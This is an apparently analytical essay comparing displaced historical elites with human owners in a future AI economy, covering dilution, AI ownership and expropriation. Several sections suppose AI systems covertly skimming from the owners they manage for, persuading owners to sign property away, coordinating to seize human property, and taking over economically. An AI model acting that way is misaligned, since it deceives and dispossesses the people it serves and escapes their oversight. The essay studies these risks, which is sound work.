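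Violent upheaval does not reliably predict whether a displaced elite lost its wealth. French nobles kept about two-thirds of their income through a revolution and two decades of war, while the Japanese government took much of the samurai's income before their main revolts, and India ended the princes' privy purses by a vote in parliament. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* that only violent shocks have greatly reduced inequality: mass-mobilisation wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues. Russia in 1917, China after 1946 and Japan after its defeat all fit his claim. The French, samurai and Indian cases don't refute it, because he is explaining inequality in whole societies, which can stay the same even when one class loses everything to a new set of rich people.

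Taiwan shows how hard Scheidel's claim is to test. There was no war on the island during its land reform, but the government acted partly because it feared the Communists across the strait. A reviewer in The Anarchist Library objects that Scheidel counts threats of violence as violence when he discusses land reform in Latin America. If threats count, Taiwan and Ireland both support him. But some threat of unrest lies behind almost every land reform, so hardly any could count against him. Iacono (2018), in *Book Review*, hopes that other scholars will look for peaceful routes to equality.

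### Did taking from one class frighten the others?

If Guive is right, other owners should lend and invest less after a government takes one class's property. The outcomes in France after 1793, Japan after 1876 and India after 1971 were quite different.

After the lords in France lost their dues, other owners did lose property too. The government defaulted on two-thirds of its debt four years after it abolished the last feudal dues. But it was paying for a war and might have defaulted even if the lords had kept their dues. Farming seems to have suffered little.

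In Japan credit grew quickly after the bond exchange, and landlords kept their land until the occupation 70 years later.

After India abolished the princes' privy purses in 1971, it kept paying its bondholders, and investment rose as a share of national income during the 1970s, although much of it was public. The government later limited holdings of farmland and urban land. But it had already nationalised the largest private banks in 1969, so ending the purses looks like part of a wider programme rather than the cause of the land limits.

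Confiscation went much further in Russia and China, where the state forced the peasants who had received land into collective farms. In Japan and Taiwan, the new owners kept their farms and became a conservative force. Chiang and colleagues compared 6,408 Japanese localities and found that right-wing parties won about 1.5 percentage points more of the vote in 1955 for each 25-point rise in the share of households that received land. The new owners apparently wanted stability because they now had something to lose. In surveys in Taiwan, people in townships where more households had received land were no keener on markets than others, but they were more likely to think that opposition parties made politics chaotic. Gratitude is an unlikely explanation for the Japanese vote, because a Socialist prime minister had led the government during part of the reform.

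Japan's new owners also invested. Kitamura (2022), in *Tillers of Prosperity*, finds that the land reform led farmers to use more low-cost machinery when it became available. Ramseyer (2015), in *The Fable of Land Reform*, denies that the reform raised productivity and argues that well-informed local elites had used leases to give farmers credit. Even if Ramseyer is right, the harm came from farmers losing landlords as lenders, not from owners being too frightened to invest.

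In Taiwan, the KMT confiscated rural land but failed to carry out its plan to reform urban landownership. Liao and Chu trace that failure to the concessions landlords had won in 1953. Whether confiscation spread to other owners seems to have depended more on their power to stop it than on how badly a government had treated its first victims.

### How much fifteen rows can show

Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, but the table has only 15 rows. With so few cases, it is easy to find a condition that fits after seeing the results, and the power to block a law may be one such condition. The cases are also not independent, because Taiwan copied Japan, both were responding to China, and the Chinese Communists had learned from the Russians.

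Dramatic losses also leave better records. A class that loses its function but keeps collecting rents gives historians little to write about. Suppose 100 classes lost their function, and 20 of them then lost their wealth. If historians wrote about 18 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, a reader would find 26 cases and conclude that 69 percent of such classes lost their wealth, when the true figure was 20 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the table cannot show how likely a displaced elite is to lose its property.

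Most of these classes also lost their function during or soon after a war or revolution, which could have cost them their wealth even if they had still been useful. Russian factory owners were still running their factories in 1918 and lost them anyway. Britain's landowners came closest to losing their function in peacetime, and they kept more than almost anyone else. Peace may have protected them, but so may the slow pace of change or their seats in the House of Lords, and one case is not enough to separate these explanations.

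The choice of 30 years also matters. In 1891, 30 years after emancipation, Russia's nobles would have looked like one of the more successful classes in the table, but by 1918 they were among the least successful.

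## Whether human owners would be outgrown in an AI economy

People could end up owning a tiny part of an AI economy even if nobody took their property. Beren Millidge, the essayist who compares humanity's future with the decline of the landed aristocracy, argued this in May 2024. He assumes that people own all the capital at the start, that some AIs become independent businesses, and that courts keep enforcing property law. He gives five reasons why the human share would still shrink: new kinds of capital appear, nobody can invest in all of them, some profit goes to newcomers, these losses compound, and owners have little control over the people or AIs who manage their companies.

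David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, drew the same comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours. English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, he said, yet they largely missed out on the new wealth and ended up a little poorer while the country grew much richer. But Britain's landowners were still dominant in the early 1870s, about a century after industrialisation began, so their decline is better evidence that a class can be outgrown without confiscation than that it happens quickly.

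### New kinds of capital

Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was land. Beren argues that factories and railways then earned higher returns than land, so an industrialist who started with a small loan could overtake a landowner. AI could likewise make today's assets less important than computing power, AI systems and things nobody has invented yet. Diversifying through a stock-market index offers only partial protection, because an index mostly covers established firms and much of the growth goes to new ones. Some of these new firms need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

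In Britain, farmland became a small part of private wealth, which supports the point about new capital. The British record gives less support to the idea that old owners cannot profit from new industries, because many landowners did, though mostly as landlords.

Many people today hold the wrong assets for a similar change. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, points out that 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in real estate, but robot factories would have no use for their cheap houses. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, have grown from 8 to 19 percent of American corporate capital since 2000. Duvenaud made the same point about Anthropic and xAI, which were both private when he spoke.

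These figures suggest which people would fall behind, but the founders and large investors who own the new firms are also human, so their gains over other people would leave humanity's total share unchanged.

### Leaks that compound

Suppose people owned all the capital and lent it to independent AI firms. To keep the whole gain, they would have to charge each firm the most it could pay, which they could not know. A firm that could earn 30 percent on capital borrowed at a going rate of 10 percent would keep the other 20. Beren argues that landlords once took nearly everything a tenant farmer could spare because they knew what a field would yield, but that they could not judge what a factory site was worth.

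British coal royalties of a few pence a ton fit this well, but the Grosvenors' London leases do not, because the family eventually came to own the houses that builders had put up on its land.

Beren then argues that even a small leak is fatal in the long run. If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share in each round of growth, after 69 rounds they have

0.99⁶⁹ = 0.50,

or half of what they started with. He thinks newcomers take more than half of the new value in practice. If the owners keep only half of their share each round, they have less than 1 percent left after seven rounds (0.5⁷ = 0.008).

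These sums are correct, but they apply the loss to everything the owners have, whereas Beren describes a leak of new value. Suppose total wealth doubles and the owners lose 1 percent of their gains. Someone who started with 100 now has 199 instead of 200, so his share has fallen by half a percent. At that rate, his share would halve after 138 doublings, which would take about 365 years at 30 percent annual growth. The economy would hit physical limits long before then.

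A leak of half the gains is much more serious. Someone with 100 then has 150 instead of 200 after each doubling. At the same growth rate his share halves in about six years and falls below 1 percent in about 42. Beren's conclusion therefore needs a large leak, and it also needs the leak to run mostly one way. Suppose people lose 5 percent of their share to AIs each round, but taxes move 1 percent of the AIs' share back. If *s* is the human share, it settles where

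0.05*s* = 0.01(1 − *s*), so *s* = 1/6,

or about 17 percent. Some wealth flowed back to the British aristocracy too, for example when peers married American heiresses. Beren himself expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, and thinks governments may pass some of the surplus on to them.

People can grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. If their share halves each time the economy triples, their wealth grows by half. If they start out owning everything, after seven rounds they are 17 times as rich and own 0.8 percent of the economy. Beren accepts this and expects most people to live better than they do now, with their share declining over decades or even centuries. British peers did worse than that on average, but mainly in the mid-twentieth century.

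### Owners who do not manage

Shareholders usually know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone with a few shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. Beren expects AI managers to widen this gap, because they would think faster, coordinate better and work in industries that the human owners barely understood. People might lose practical control of the economy well before they lost legal ownership of it.

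Owners with weak control over their AIs could also lose wealth gradually. Suppose an AI manager charged 1 percent of assets a year and could keep the fee and reinvest it at the same return as its client. After 69 years, the client would have half of what they would have had without the fee, as in Beren's example. But if the AI worked faithfully for its owner, the owner would have no information disadvantage. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget for investment advice to get equally good AI advice, so Beren's premise depends a good deal on whether people can build AIs that serve them.

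Britain's landowners are weak evidence about whether managers would cheat human owners in an AI economy, because dishonest managers were not the landowners' main problem. The Osage are a closer precedent, because their guardians stole much of their oil money.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give citizens over the capital. Cash payments from the state give little control, a state investment fund gives more, and personally owned shares can give more still. At the extreme, each citizen would own machines and could shut them down with a switch, much as workers can strike. A switch would help an owner who knew that a manager was cheating, but Beren worries that owners would be unable to detect the cheating.

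### Spending and saving

People could be outgrown even without any leak. Suppose people and AIs both own capital that earns 30 percent a year. AIs reinvest everything, while people consume 5 percent of their wealth at the end of each year. AI wealth grows by a factor of 1.30 a year and human wealth by 1.30 × 0.95 = 1.235. The ratio of human to AI wealth therefore falls by 5 percent a year and halves in

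ln 2 ÷ −ln 0.95 = 13.5 years.

Suppose people and AIs both earn 30 percent a year, and AIs reinvest everything while people spend 5 percent of their wealth each year. The ratio of people's wealth to AIs' wealth halves in about 13.5 years, though people are 17 times as rich by then. If people start with 99 percent of all wealth, AIs catch up after about 90 years. A different rate of return would not change the ratio, as long as both sides earned it, but people's own wealth grows only if the return is above about 5.3 percent. If AIs earn 35 percent while people earn 30, the ratio halves in under eight years.

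In general, the human share holds up only if

(1 + *r*ₕ)(1 − *c*ₕ) ≥ (1 + *r*ₐ)(1 − *c*ₐ),

where *r* is the return, *c* is the fraction of wealth consumed, and the subscripts stand for humans and AIs.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people always consume 5 percent of their wealth. At a return of 30 percent, someone who owns 100 and spends a fixed 5 a year can pay for that indefinitely from the return on 16.7 (5 ÷ 0.30). The other 83.3 can grow as fast as any AI's capital. Relative to the AIs' wealth, this person's wealth falls by a sixth and no further. People would be outgrown in this way only if they kept raising their spending as they grew richer, which many probably would.

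This condition fits Britain better than any of Beren's five premises. Many landowners had little left to reinvest after living expenses and fixed payments, while successful industrialists put their profits back into the business.

### Why owners might become more entrenched

Rudolf Laine, another essayist on AI, argues that rich owners would become harder to overtake. An investor today has to find talented people, judge them correctly and persuade them to work on his project, and money alone often isn't enough. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, yet SpaceX dominates the industry. The example is imperfect because SpaceX also raised plenty of money. Once AI can do the work, an investor can buy as many copies of the best researcher as he can afford to run. A venture fund could start hundreds of companies without looking for human founders, and people without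 capital would have little chance of catching up.

Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion from growth theory. Today, a shortage of workers limits the usefulness of extra capital, since a third hammer is not much help to someone with two hands. When the rich save more, they lower the return on capital and raise wages, which limits how far they can pull ahead. Full automation would remove this limit because machines could operate the additional machines. Founders of new companies also overtake the heirs of old fortunes today, but this would end once the entrepreneurs were "pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

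Wealth would then go to the people who started richest, saved most and took about the right amount of risk. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at perhaps 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person gets all the income. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

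So Beren, Laine, Trammell and Patel all give ordinary savers reason to worry. They disagree about who would pull ahead of them.

### Who may own the capital

In Beren's account, AIs keep what they earn, while Trammell and Patel treat AIs as property whose earnings belong to their owners. If only people can own things, humanity's share of wealth stays at 100 percent, however unequally it is divided. But if AIs can own things too, and they save more or earn more than people do, the human share falls. One of Duvenaud's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* raised this objection in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay.

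Current law supports Trammell and Patel's position. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that the law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, which cannot own assets. But people have found ways to leave money to non-humans. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million for the care of her dog, Trouble, though a judge cut the amount to $2 million. Unlike a dog, an AI could manage its own trust fund, and the article warns that managing someone else's property can easily turn into holding property of one's own.

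*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers corporations run by AIs, which would accumulate resources if they succeeded. A human owner of such a corporation would have good reason to stop the AI from spending the corporation's assets on its own goals, but could do so only if he noticed the spending.

Duvenaud doubts that people could deny AIs legal personhood forever if AIs did most of the work and argued their own case better than people could. Beren is more hopeful. He wants people to prevent AIs from trading and supporting themselves independently, and he sees little direct profit in building AIs that do not follow human wishes. Guive wants AIs to have property rights, which would permit the dilution that a ban on AI ownership would prevent.

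A ban on AI ownership would not settle how many resources AIs use. The economist Anton Korinek, whose work features in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, treats both humans and AIs as entities that absorb scarce resources and contribute to the economy. In those terms, AIs could absorb nearly all of a country's electricity even if people owned every power station.

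Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe an economy in which AIs own capital and respect human property. They expect the human-owned share to vanish. But the human part of the economy they describe grows slowly because it runs on human work, with AI at most as a tool. If people rented their machines to AIs instead, they could earn the same return as AI owners, and their share would depend on how much each side saved.

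### A simulated takeover by purchase

Growiec and colleagues also point out that it makes no difference to a country's residents whether foreigners or independent AIs receive the profits. A simulation of foreign ownership can therefore give a rough idea of how AI ownership might grow.

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) modelled a country like Britain that buys its AI from a foreign company. The company's mark-up over the cost of providing the service comes to about 13 percent of the country's output every year, and it spends this money on shares in the country's businesses. In the long run it owns about 70 percent of the country's capital, without breaking any law or forcing anyone to sell.

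The table shows how much this result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Foreign-owned share of capital |
|---|---|
| No tax, all profit reinvested in the country | 69% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 51% |
| 30% tax on the mark-up, paid out to residents | 40% |
| Mark-up rises as automation deepens | 82% |
| Company takes all its profit out as goods | 0% |
| Strong competition removes the mark-up | Close to 0% |

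Wossnig chose the size of the mark-up for illustration, and AI companies were still losing money at the time. The main result also assumes no trade in goods, so the company can spend its profit only on the country's assets. Wossnig treats 70 percent as one end of a range. The country does no better at the other end, where the company takes all its profit out as goods, which leaves output at about 70 percent of what it would otherwise be.

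In another experiment, without the mark-up, a foreign owner started with 60 percent of the capital and fell below 5 percent after about 170 periods, because domestic savers and the state bought most of the new shares. The two experiments use different versions of the model, so they can't be compared cleanly, but they support Beren's view that owning most of the capital at the start gives little protection. A profit that competitors could not erode, reinvested every year, helped the foreign owner much more than a large initial stake.

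### Is relative decline bad?

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, agrees with most of Beren's forecast but thinks a peaceful decline could be good. He points out that many individual aristocrats, like most other people, gained from industrialisation even as the aristocracy lost influence. People in an AI economy could live on their property as retirees live on savings, and trade with AIs to mutual benefit. If AIs have interests that matter morally, he argues, people shouldn't object to AIs gaining influence, just as parents don't object when their children do.

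The comparison with aristocrats is too reassuring in one respect, because aristocratic families could join the economy that had outgrown them. A landowner's son could run a factory, and his granddaughter could become an engineer. People could not join an AI economy this way if AIs did all the valuable work better. Barnett suggests that people might upload their minds to computers and join the AIs, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

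A declining share could also leave people able to afford less of what AI cannot produce more of, such as land. Suppose total wealth grows a thousandfold while the human share falls from 100 to 10 percent. People are then a hundred times as rich and can buy far more factory goods. But if land prices rise as fast as total wealth, their money buys only a tenth as much land. Duvenaud expects such competition to begin after a long and pleasant period, once the machine economy has grown enough to make some basic resource scarce. A family that already owned its land would not have to outbid anyone, although it might have to sell if property taxes rose with the land's value.

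## Whether human owners would be expropriated in an AI economy

Dilution would leave people with everything they own, though it would make up a smaller part of the total. Some writers expect AIs, or whoever controls them, to take human property outright. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Others leave an owner's property alone because they need him, because they fear him, because the same rule protects what they own, or because they wish him well.
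2. Once AI can do all useful work, nobody will need human owners, and they will be too weak to fight.
3. AIs could take human property without putting their own at risk.
4. Neither AIs nor the people who control them will care enough about human owners to hold back.

If all four are true, human owners will keep their property only until someone stronger wants it. The first premise omits at least one protection that mattered in the past: the law can be difficult to change. A turnout rule saved the property of Germany's princes in 1926, but India's voting rules only delayed the end of the privy purses, so the omission does not weaken the argument much.

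### Being needed and being feared

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the most detailed case for the second premise. It argues that governments look after citizens partly because citizens vote, but perhaps more because a state cannot run without them. Citizens pay the taxes, staff the police and the army, and write and apply the laws. A government that harms too many of them loses revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to shoot. AI could replace citizens in all these roles. The state would then be funded by taxes on AI companies, and it could use surveillance to stop protests before they began. The paper acknowledges that governments have often seized property, but argues that their reliance on people limited how much they could take.

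The paper's main real-world example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and so can ignore its citizens. The example is suggestive but imperfect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Every oil state also still needs human soldiers and officials, even if it hires some from abroad.

The historical cases complicate the paper's argument. Revolutionary governments often took an elite's property because they needed peasants to fight for them. A government with an AI army would not need to win peasants over, so it would lack one of the most common motives for taking property, even though it would face fewer obstacles to doing so.

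Some economists reply that people would still have work because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, since an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Kulveit (2026) responds in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that an AI's time is not scarce in this way. It can start another copy of itself to do the typing, and the only cost is that of running the copy. If that is a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, nobody will pay a human typist more, and he could not live on that wage even though comparative advantage still holds.

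Human owners might keep some power to do damage. In his interview with Filan, Guive said that a stronger side often takes heavy losses in defeating insurgents, and Filan added that AIs with more valuable equipment would have more to lose, unless they were also better at guarding it. Some past elites were paid because they could cause trouble, but others were crushed for it. The second premise seems fairly likely to hold in the long run, if AI becomes as capable as it assumes.

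### Ownership as an entry in a database

Economic models usually assume that property is secure. Kulveit objects that owning something often means only that a state or company has the owner's name in a database. That record is worth something as long as a state has the force to back it up, can tell who is breaking the rules, and is willing to enforce them impartially.

This should worry shareholders in particular. In an AI economy, most human wealth would probably be shares, and whoever controlled the share register could cancel them without physically seizing any property, much as governments ended stipends and privy purses.

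Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality assumed that people would go on owning the capital. It provoked some of the bluntest statements of the expropriation argument, several of which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Dos Capital*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, compared human property claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that property had certainly not been robust to changes of this size in the past. Mowshowitz himself expects AIs to end up with nearly all the capital if the law lets them own any. He thinks that if people lose theirs too slowly, AIs may coordinate to take the rest while continuing to respect one another's property.

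Habryka's claim is too broad. Most French nobles still had land after the Revolution, and Japan's farmers had better land titles after the 1870s than before. Zvi's version fits the cases better, since he expects AIs to take one group's property while keeping property rights for themselves. Yudkowsky instead doubts that a superintelligent AI would have any use for human law, and past cases of humans replacing other humans can't settle that question.

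### Would an AI fear being next?

Guive, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, offers the strongest reply to the third premise. He wants the law to let AIs earn wages and own property. Each AI would then have savings to protect and would know that better AIs were coming. The best model of any year would eventually be as economically useless as people, so it too would need the rule that owners keep their property even when nobody needs their work. He doesn't rely on AIs having an instinct for property. Hunter-gatherers had very little of it, and their groups sometimes killed a skilled hunter who refused to share.

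Guive considers three property rules that AIs might prefer to the present one. The first would give property only to a single dominant AI, and he accepts that his argument fails if one AI outgrows the rest of the economy so fast that it needs nobody else. In January 2026 he put the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent, because AI research also needs chips and data, which take time to produce. The second rule would protect only AIs with a superhuman ability to coordinate. He doubts this group would hold together, because its members could still hide their capabilities and later break their agreements. The third would protect AIs and exclude humans.

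Filan pressed Guive hardest on whether AIs could exclude humans safely. Guive had imagined three kinds of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. Filan asked why the AIs would not exclude only those who did nothing useful, since the A AIs would still be working. Guive answered that the A AIs would one day stop being useful but still own their savings, so a rule that allowed the idle to be dispossessed would be bad for them too.

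Filan then supposed that some AIs could never become obsolete and did 60 percent of the work, while weaker ones did the other 40. Guive thought the weaker AIs would see what had happened to people and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan replied that the strong AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. He argued that this made conquest more tempting than it would be in Alaska, since a conqueror can't use land to copy himself. Guive pointed out that the weaker AIs could wreck their data centre before it was seized, and that the economy might always need small, cheap models for simple jobs. They agreed that how hard future computers would be to break was an open question.

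They also argued about animals. People take what they want from pigs without worrying about the precedent, even though pigs plainly don't want to die. Guive said that animals, unlike people, cannot understand or keep a bargain. Amazon uses contracts and software that a beach ice cream seller could not understand, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. This example is weak because the seller is protected by police and courts that Amazon does not control. Guive argued more convincingly that most people have never imagined a more capable species coming after them, while every AI would know that its successors were coming.

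Much of this exchange is about whether AIs would dispossess anyone who is no longer useful. AIs should fear that rule most, because they could become obsolete themselves. They have less reason to fear a rule against humans, since it would never apply to them. Guive replies that most natural divisions never lead to war, and that future alliances would probably mix people and AIs. This gives some reason to think that AIs would not want to single out humans, but it does not show that doing so would endanger them.

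### Where past successors drew the line

History mostly supports the pessimists on the third premise. When governments took property from samurai, Native nations and princes, most other owners were safe, though in Russia and China the peasants who gained land could not defend it later. An AI deciding whether to join in expropriating humans would therefore have to consider whether it could defend itself against the other AIs.

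It might also be hard to separate the owners being expropriated from everyone else. China's land reformers had written rules about who counted as rich, and activists still attacked hardworking farmers. In an AI economy, a company could have both human and AI shareholders, and an AI that earned its income by managing a family's fortune would lose that income if others took the fortune.

How much an AI would risk depends on how much there is to take. Suppose people own *h* units of wealth for every unit that AIs own, and AIs that join in the seizure share it in proportion to what they have. Suppose also that joining in gives each AI a chance *p* of later losing everything. On average an AI gains only if

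(1 + *h*)(1 − *p*) > 1, or *p* < *h* ÷ (1 + *h*).

If people own as much as AIs do, an AI gains on average from expropriating them when the risk of later losing its own property is below 50 percent. If people own 1 percent as much, it gains only when that risk is below about 1 percent. Owning a smaller share could therefore make people safer, but only if AIs saw some danger in the precedent. A small share is not protection by itself, since India's government abolished the privy purses it paid to former princes even though they cost it very little.

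A few reckless AIs could also start something that the careful ones would have avoided. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of taking some human property, and that after the first seizure the others would have less reason to refrain. If there were 100 AIs and they decided independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.39,

or 39 percent. With 500 AIs it would be 92 percent. Guive found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AIs would police one another. They might, but the United States did not do this well with its own settlers, and the settlers' victims were in no position to insist.

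### Promises after the leverage has gone

People could try to protect themselves with agreements made early, while AIs still need them. Patel recommends something like this in an essay on keeping AIs inside existing law. He argues that because people now have nearly all the computing power, capital and factories, AIs that deal with them will grow faster than AIs that don't. Later, the relationship between AIs and people might resemble the one between workers and pensioners. Americans with six-figure incomes pay roughly a fifth of their income to support the old, mostly because paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating, though they might leave if the rate were 99 percent.

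Owners would negotiate while they had leverage but depend on payments made after they had lost it, as India's princes and China's last emperor did. Pensioners are in a better position because they vote and workers expect to grow old. A comment on Patel's essay says that groups which lost their economic power have seldom, if ever, kept their political power, citing the European aristocracy. "If ever" is too strong, since Britain's landowners kept their veto for over 30 years after their rents began to fall, but that is a short time for someone who hopes to live on capital indefinitely.

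Japan kept its promise to pay the samurai's bonds, perhaps because banks and other investors soon held most of them, and a default would have hurt owners the government still needed. By the same logic, people would be safer holding the same shares as AIs than living on an allowance paid only to humans, which would resemble the privy purses that India stopped paying its former princes. Shared ownership doesn't always protect people, since the Bolsheviks cancelled nearly everyone's bonds.

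People who are free to sell their property claims can lose them. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises a scenario in which people hold property rights over galaxies and the rich buy up other people's. It argues that someone has to decide to make such claims tradable, and could decide not to. Poor samurai and many Native families soon lost the assets they were free to sell. Designers of a human endowment would have to choose between making it hard to cancel and making it hard to sell.

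Another proposal relies on trade instead of precedent. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that present law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, war 1, attacking a peaceful opponent 4, and being attacked while peaceful 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). If AIs could make contracts and own property, trade might raise the value of peace to 5, and neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner.

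Guive points out that the proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. Once they don't, the 2 shrinks towards zero for the AIs and the dilemma returns. People could still rent out land and machines, but an AI strong enough to seize them would not need to pay rent. The proposal could therefore keep the peace during a transition, but it offers little to people who live entirely on capital.

### Taken by AIs, by the state or by other people

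The argument that human owners would be expropriated often treats several different events as one. AIs might take human property for themselves. A government might take it using AIs that obey orders, or a small group of people who control the AIs might do so. Voters might also tax large owners heavily and share out the money, which would hurt individual owners but leave the property with people.

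The historical cases involve people taking property from other people, so they are much better evidence of what humans would do in an AI economy than of what AIs would do. They suggest that large owners would have reason to worry about expropriation by other people. Many people would have few shares or none, and could see the owners much as Indian voters saw the princes.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks something like this is quite likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he argues that governments will have many chances to insist that AIs obey them and not only the companies that built them. Even if they don't, power may be spread too widely among companies and governments for anyone to stage a coup, as it is today. The ordinary rules of democracy would then still apply. Voters who oppose wealth taxes now, when the economy needs capitalists, might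 be less generous towards immortal plutocrats who no longer work. Zvi agrees that voters would redistribute a great deal if they kept control, but doubts they would keep it.

Alexander's case for continuity depends on AIs following their instructions, and on what those instructions are. He suggests that the US government could politely ask AI companies to have their models side with the government in any conflict between the two. Asking would take little effort now and might matter enormously later. But an AI that obeys the government protects owners only as well as the government does. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, elections could continue while officials paid less and less attention to them.

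*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more confident about existing institutions. It compares people who want radical change before AGI to Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial society but wrongly predicted that they would end in crisis. Instead, wages rose and political power spread, which the essay credits to liberal institutions. The comparison is a fair warning against extending a trend too far. But Marx's mistake is weak evidence about a time when nobody needs workers, because industrial workers could strike, and employers and armies needed them.

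Alexander does not think rule by a few rich owners is the most likely outcome. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026), he called it a "tiny shoreline" between two much larger possibilities, annihilation and plenty. If he is right, owning more shares would make little difference in most futures, because everyone in them would be either dead or rich.

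### How human owners differ from past elites

In some ways, human owners look worse off than ruined nobles, who could find work, marry into new money or emigrate. People in an AI economy might not be able to do any of these. In a discussion with Filan, Guive thought it plausible that people could upgrade themselves enough to stay useful, but Filan noted that engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, while nobody designed the brain that way.

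Human owners may also be easier to persuade to give up their property than the nobles were. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AIs to a five-year-old dealing with adults, who can change what the child wants and know far more about what things are worth. An AI that could persuade an owner to sign property over might not need to break any law.

Human owners could be harder to expropriate than France's nobles or Japan's samurai, who were small minorities. If ownership were widespread, owners could be most of the electorate, which would protect them as long as elections mattered and only people could vote. If AIs could vote too, they could become the majority by running more copies. Guive's proposal would give AIs property and contract rights but not the vote, which is probably wise from a human owner's point of view.

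AIs might also resent human owners either less or more than peasants resented lords. If an AI had preferences of its own and had to give all its earnings to an idle owner, it would be in much the same position as a French peasant paying feudal dues. Guive fears that denying AIs any rights would unite them against people, and cites Haiti, where the first ruler after the slaves' revolution ordered a massacre of the remaining French in 1804. Patel likewise wants people to honour their contracts with AIs and not to mistreat them.

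The largest difference concerns the fourth premise, about goodwill. People are trying to design their successors, which no past elite got to do. The samurai lost their incomes even though they had former comrades in government, but an AI trained to care about people, or to obey the law, could be far more reliable than an old comrade if the training worked. An AI that cared about people might still not protect owners' wealth. Alexander mentions that AIs might be so benevolent that they level out everyone's wealth, though he doubts that companies or governments would build AIs that followed their own moral judgement.

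Filan asked why property rights for AIs would be necessary if engineers could make AIs care about people. Guive answered that the first AIs will probably be easy to align, but that their values may drift over many generations. He wants AIs to have a selfish reason to respect human property by then. He puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10 percent even if AIs get property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't. He also expects some people to lose their property in future wars and revolutions, as has happened before.
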